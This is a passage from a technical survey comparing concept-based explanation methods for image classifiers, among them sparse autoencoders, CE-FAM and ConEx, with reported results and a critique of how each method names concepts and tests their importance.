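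The percentage that the method prints beside each concept is that concept's share of the reconstructed activations. The formula doesn't include the class score, so a concept could account for 30% of the activity in an image and have no effect on the class. The deletion test measures the effect on the prediction, so it is the better guide to importance.

### Concept graphs

Hossain and colleagues use factorisation to build a new classifier. They cut each image into overlapping patches 70 pixels wide, run them through a pretrained network, and factorise the results into a small number of concepts. Each concept becomes a node in a graph. A graph attention network, which lets every node take in information from the others, makes the prediction. Coloured boxes show the patches where a concept is strong, and the gradient of the class probability measures how sensitive the prediction is to each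 node.

To test this ranking, the researchers removed nodes from most to least important and compared the result with removal in random order. For photographs of ambulances and recreational vehicles, the area under the probability curve was 0.706 with their ranking and 0.855 with random order. A lower area means the probability fell sooner, so the ranking was informative. The random baseline is useful because removing nodes in any order would eventually make the probability fall.

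On PH2, a collection of skin photographs, the system used an average of only two of its ten concepts and reached an AUC of 0.960, compared with 0.903 for an ordinary ResNet-50. A 15% test set would contain only about 30 of the collection's 200 images, so the difference may not mean much. The researchers added names such as "lesion-boundary-like" after looking at examples. The suffix "-like" is a sensible reminder that the name describes what people saw.

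The graph network is a new classifier, so its explanation doesn't apply to the network a hospital may already use. CAM has the same limitation when someone has to rebuild a network to use it.

### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder also splits activations into directions, but it usually looks for many more of them, often several times the number of channels. It is a small extra network that turns the activations $a$ at one position into a long list of feature strengths $h$, and then tries to rebuild $a$ from them:

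$$h = \mathrm{ReLU}(Ea+b), \qquad \min_{E,\,b,\,D}\; \lVert a - Dh\rVert^2 + \lambda\sum_m h_m$$

The matrices $E$ and $D$ and the vector $b$ are learned from many images, with the columns of $D$ held to a fixed length. The second term penalises the total strength of the features, so most of them are zero at any one position. A network might store more features than it has channels, as long as only a few are present at a time. If so, the learned features should be easier to name than the channels.

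In a vision model, researchers can apply the autoencoder to each cell or token and map how strong a feature is at each position. As with other maps from transformers, a token may hold information from elsewhere in the image, so the map may not show where the feature is. A person or a language model names each feature afterwards by looking at the images in which it is strongest. To test a feature's importance, researchers set it to zero, rebuild the activations and run the rest of the network to see how the output changes.

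The reconstruction always leaves out part of the activations, and that part may matter for the prediction. The features also depend on choices such as the length of the list and the size of $\lambda$. A short list might have one feature for fur, while a longer list might split it into striped fur and plain fur, and neither version is obviously correct.

### Concept scores from CLIP

Kuroki and Yamasaki's CE-FAM attaches a small branch to the classifier's feature maps and trains it to reproduce CLIP's embedding of the image, a list of numbers that can be compared with any phrase. Comparing the branch's output with "blue feather" gives a score for that concept. Grad-CAM then makes a map from the gradients of this score, which shows where the network's channels carry information about blue feathers.

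A network can contain this information without the classifier using it. A network that has learned to recognise cats by their ears may still have channels from which the branch can read the colour of the sofa. CE-FAM therefore adds a second step. It takes the 20 or so channels most important to a concept, replaces their values one at a time with the layer's average, and measures how much the class probability falls.

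The researchers checked the maps against Broden's outlines. They counted a map as a hit if its accuracy was more than halfway between that of a random region and that of a perfect one. For each concept they took the best of up to four candidate maps.

| Method, on ResNet-50 | Objects | Parts | Colours | Materials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP-Dissect (one channel per map) | 21.5% | 11.3% | 27.0% | 19.8% |
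| WWW (one channel per map) | 15.4% | 5.2% | 18.5% | 6.3% |
| CE-FAM | 43.6% | 18.5% | 11.4% | 25.5% |

Combining channels improved the results for objects, parts and materials but worsened them for colours. The hit rates are generally low, and choosing the best of four maps requires the outlines, which a user wouldn't have. When the researchers used only each method's first choice, CE-FAM's average hit rate fell from 24.7% to 14.9%.

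In one example, ResNet-50 mistook an indigo bunting, a blue bird, for a goldfinch. CE-FAM gave "yellow" a large negative contribution to "indigo bunting", and covering the yellow patches corrected the prediction. This supports the explanation, but covering the patches hid their shape and texture as well as their colour, so turning them blue would have been a better test.

### ConEx: checking the names against the image

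*ConEx* (Elisha, Barkan and colleagues, 2026) also uses a language model to generate phrases that describe each class. A segmentation program, GroundedSAM, then tries to outline what each phrase describes in the class's images, and ConEx discards phrases for which GroundedSAM finds a match in fewer than 15% of the images. For each remaining phrase, ConEx takes 100 outlined segments that show the concept and 100 that show other things. The concept's direction is the difference between the average activations of the two sets.

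ConEx uses this direction as a set of channel weights, much as CAM uses the weights for a class, and combines the resulting map with layer-wise relevance propagation to show where the concept affected the decision. To measure importance, it blanks out the region where concept $k$ is strong and calculates the relative fall in the class probability:

$$w^c_k = \frac{p_c(x) - p_c(x\setminus k)}{p_c(x)}$$

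If blanking out a hornbill's yellow beak lowers the probability from 0.8 to 0.6, the beak's importance is 0.25. The method doesn't produce concept maps for vision transformers, because their tokens mix information from different places.

In a user test, 58 people saw an image with one concept highlighted and chose which of five sets of example images matched it. They could choose up to three sets, or none. They were right 72.13% of the time with ConEx, compared with 58.47% for ACE, which clusters image segments, and 34.32% for MCD, another automatic method. ConEx's concepts are evidently easier to recognise. Participants also rated how well the concepts fitted the class at 8.5 out of 10, but a language model chose the phrases to fit the class, so the rating would be high even if the network did not use the concepts.

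### Comparing the answers

The methods differ mainly in where they get their names and in what they change to test importance.

| Method | Source of names | How it shows place | How it measures or tests importance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named channels | Outlined images in Broden | Each channel's feature map | Gradient |
| TCAV | The user's example pictures | Doesn't | Gradient along the concept's direction |
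| CRP | A person looks at examples | Relevance map for each channel | Relevance; setting channels to zero |
| CRAFT | A person looks at examples | Heat map for each concept | Varying the concepts' strengths |
| Language-anchored decomposition | Language model and CLIP | Concept strength in each cell | Adding and removing concepts |
| Concept graphs | A person looks at examples | Boxes around patches | Gradient; removing nodes |
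| Sparse autoencoders | A person or language model looks at examples | Feature strength at each position | Setting features to zero |
| CE-FAM | Phrases matched by CLIP | Grad-CAM on a concept score | Replacing channel values |
| ConEx | Language model, checked by segmentation | Concept's direction as channel weights | Blanking out the region |

A wrong name is easiest to spot when the method shows examples, as CRP and CRAFT do, because readers can check the label against them. ConEx tests its directions on segments it hasn't used before, which catches some errors. Neither approach is conclusive if two properties always occur together. If every red patch in the examples is also shiny, a person, CLIP and a segmentation program could all call the concept "red" even though the network responds to the shine.

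Methods that begin with a list of concepts can't find what isn't on the list. A language model asked to describe a safe, for example, is unlikely to mention a watermark. ConEx also discards concepts that cover too little of the object, so it would probably drop a tag in the corner of the image. The researchers count the exclusion of misleading cues as an advantage, but it is a serious flaw for a developer trying to find those cues. CRP, CRAFT and sparse autoencoders start from the network's activations and are more likely to reveal something unexpected, if someone recognises it in the examples.

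CRP avoids the problem of competing factorisations by using the channels as they are, but these can have mixed meanings. TCAV avoids it because the user's examples determine the concept, although the direction still depends on how one fits it. For the factorisation methods, the best available check is to repeat the procedure with different images or settings and see which concepts appear again.

Interventions on channels or concepts can distinguish features that lie in the same place, while ConEx's test can't. In the photograph where the stripes and ears share a cell, blanking out that region reduces the scores of both P and Q to zero, but setting the stripe channel to zero lowers only P's score. However, a channel may carry several features, and removing one of two redundant channels may change nothing. Deletion tests reduce the redundancy problem by removing concepts cumulatively.

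A successful intervention inside the network shows that a direction affects the class score, but not that the direction represents stripes. To confirm that, someone has to change the stripes in the photograph, leave the ears unchanged, and check that both the activation along that direction and the class score fall.
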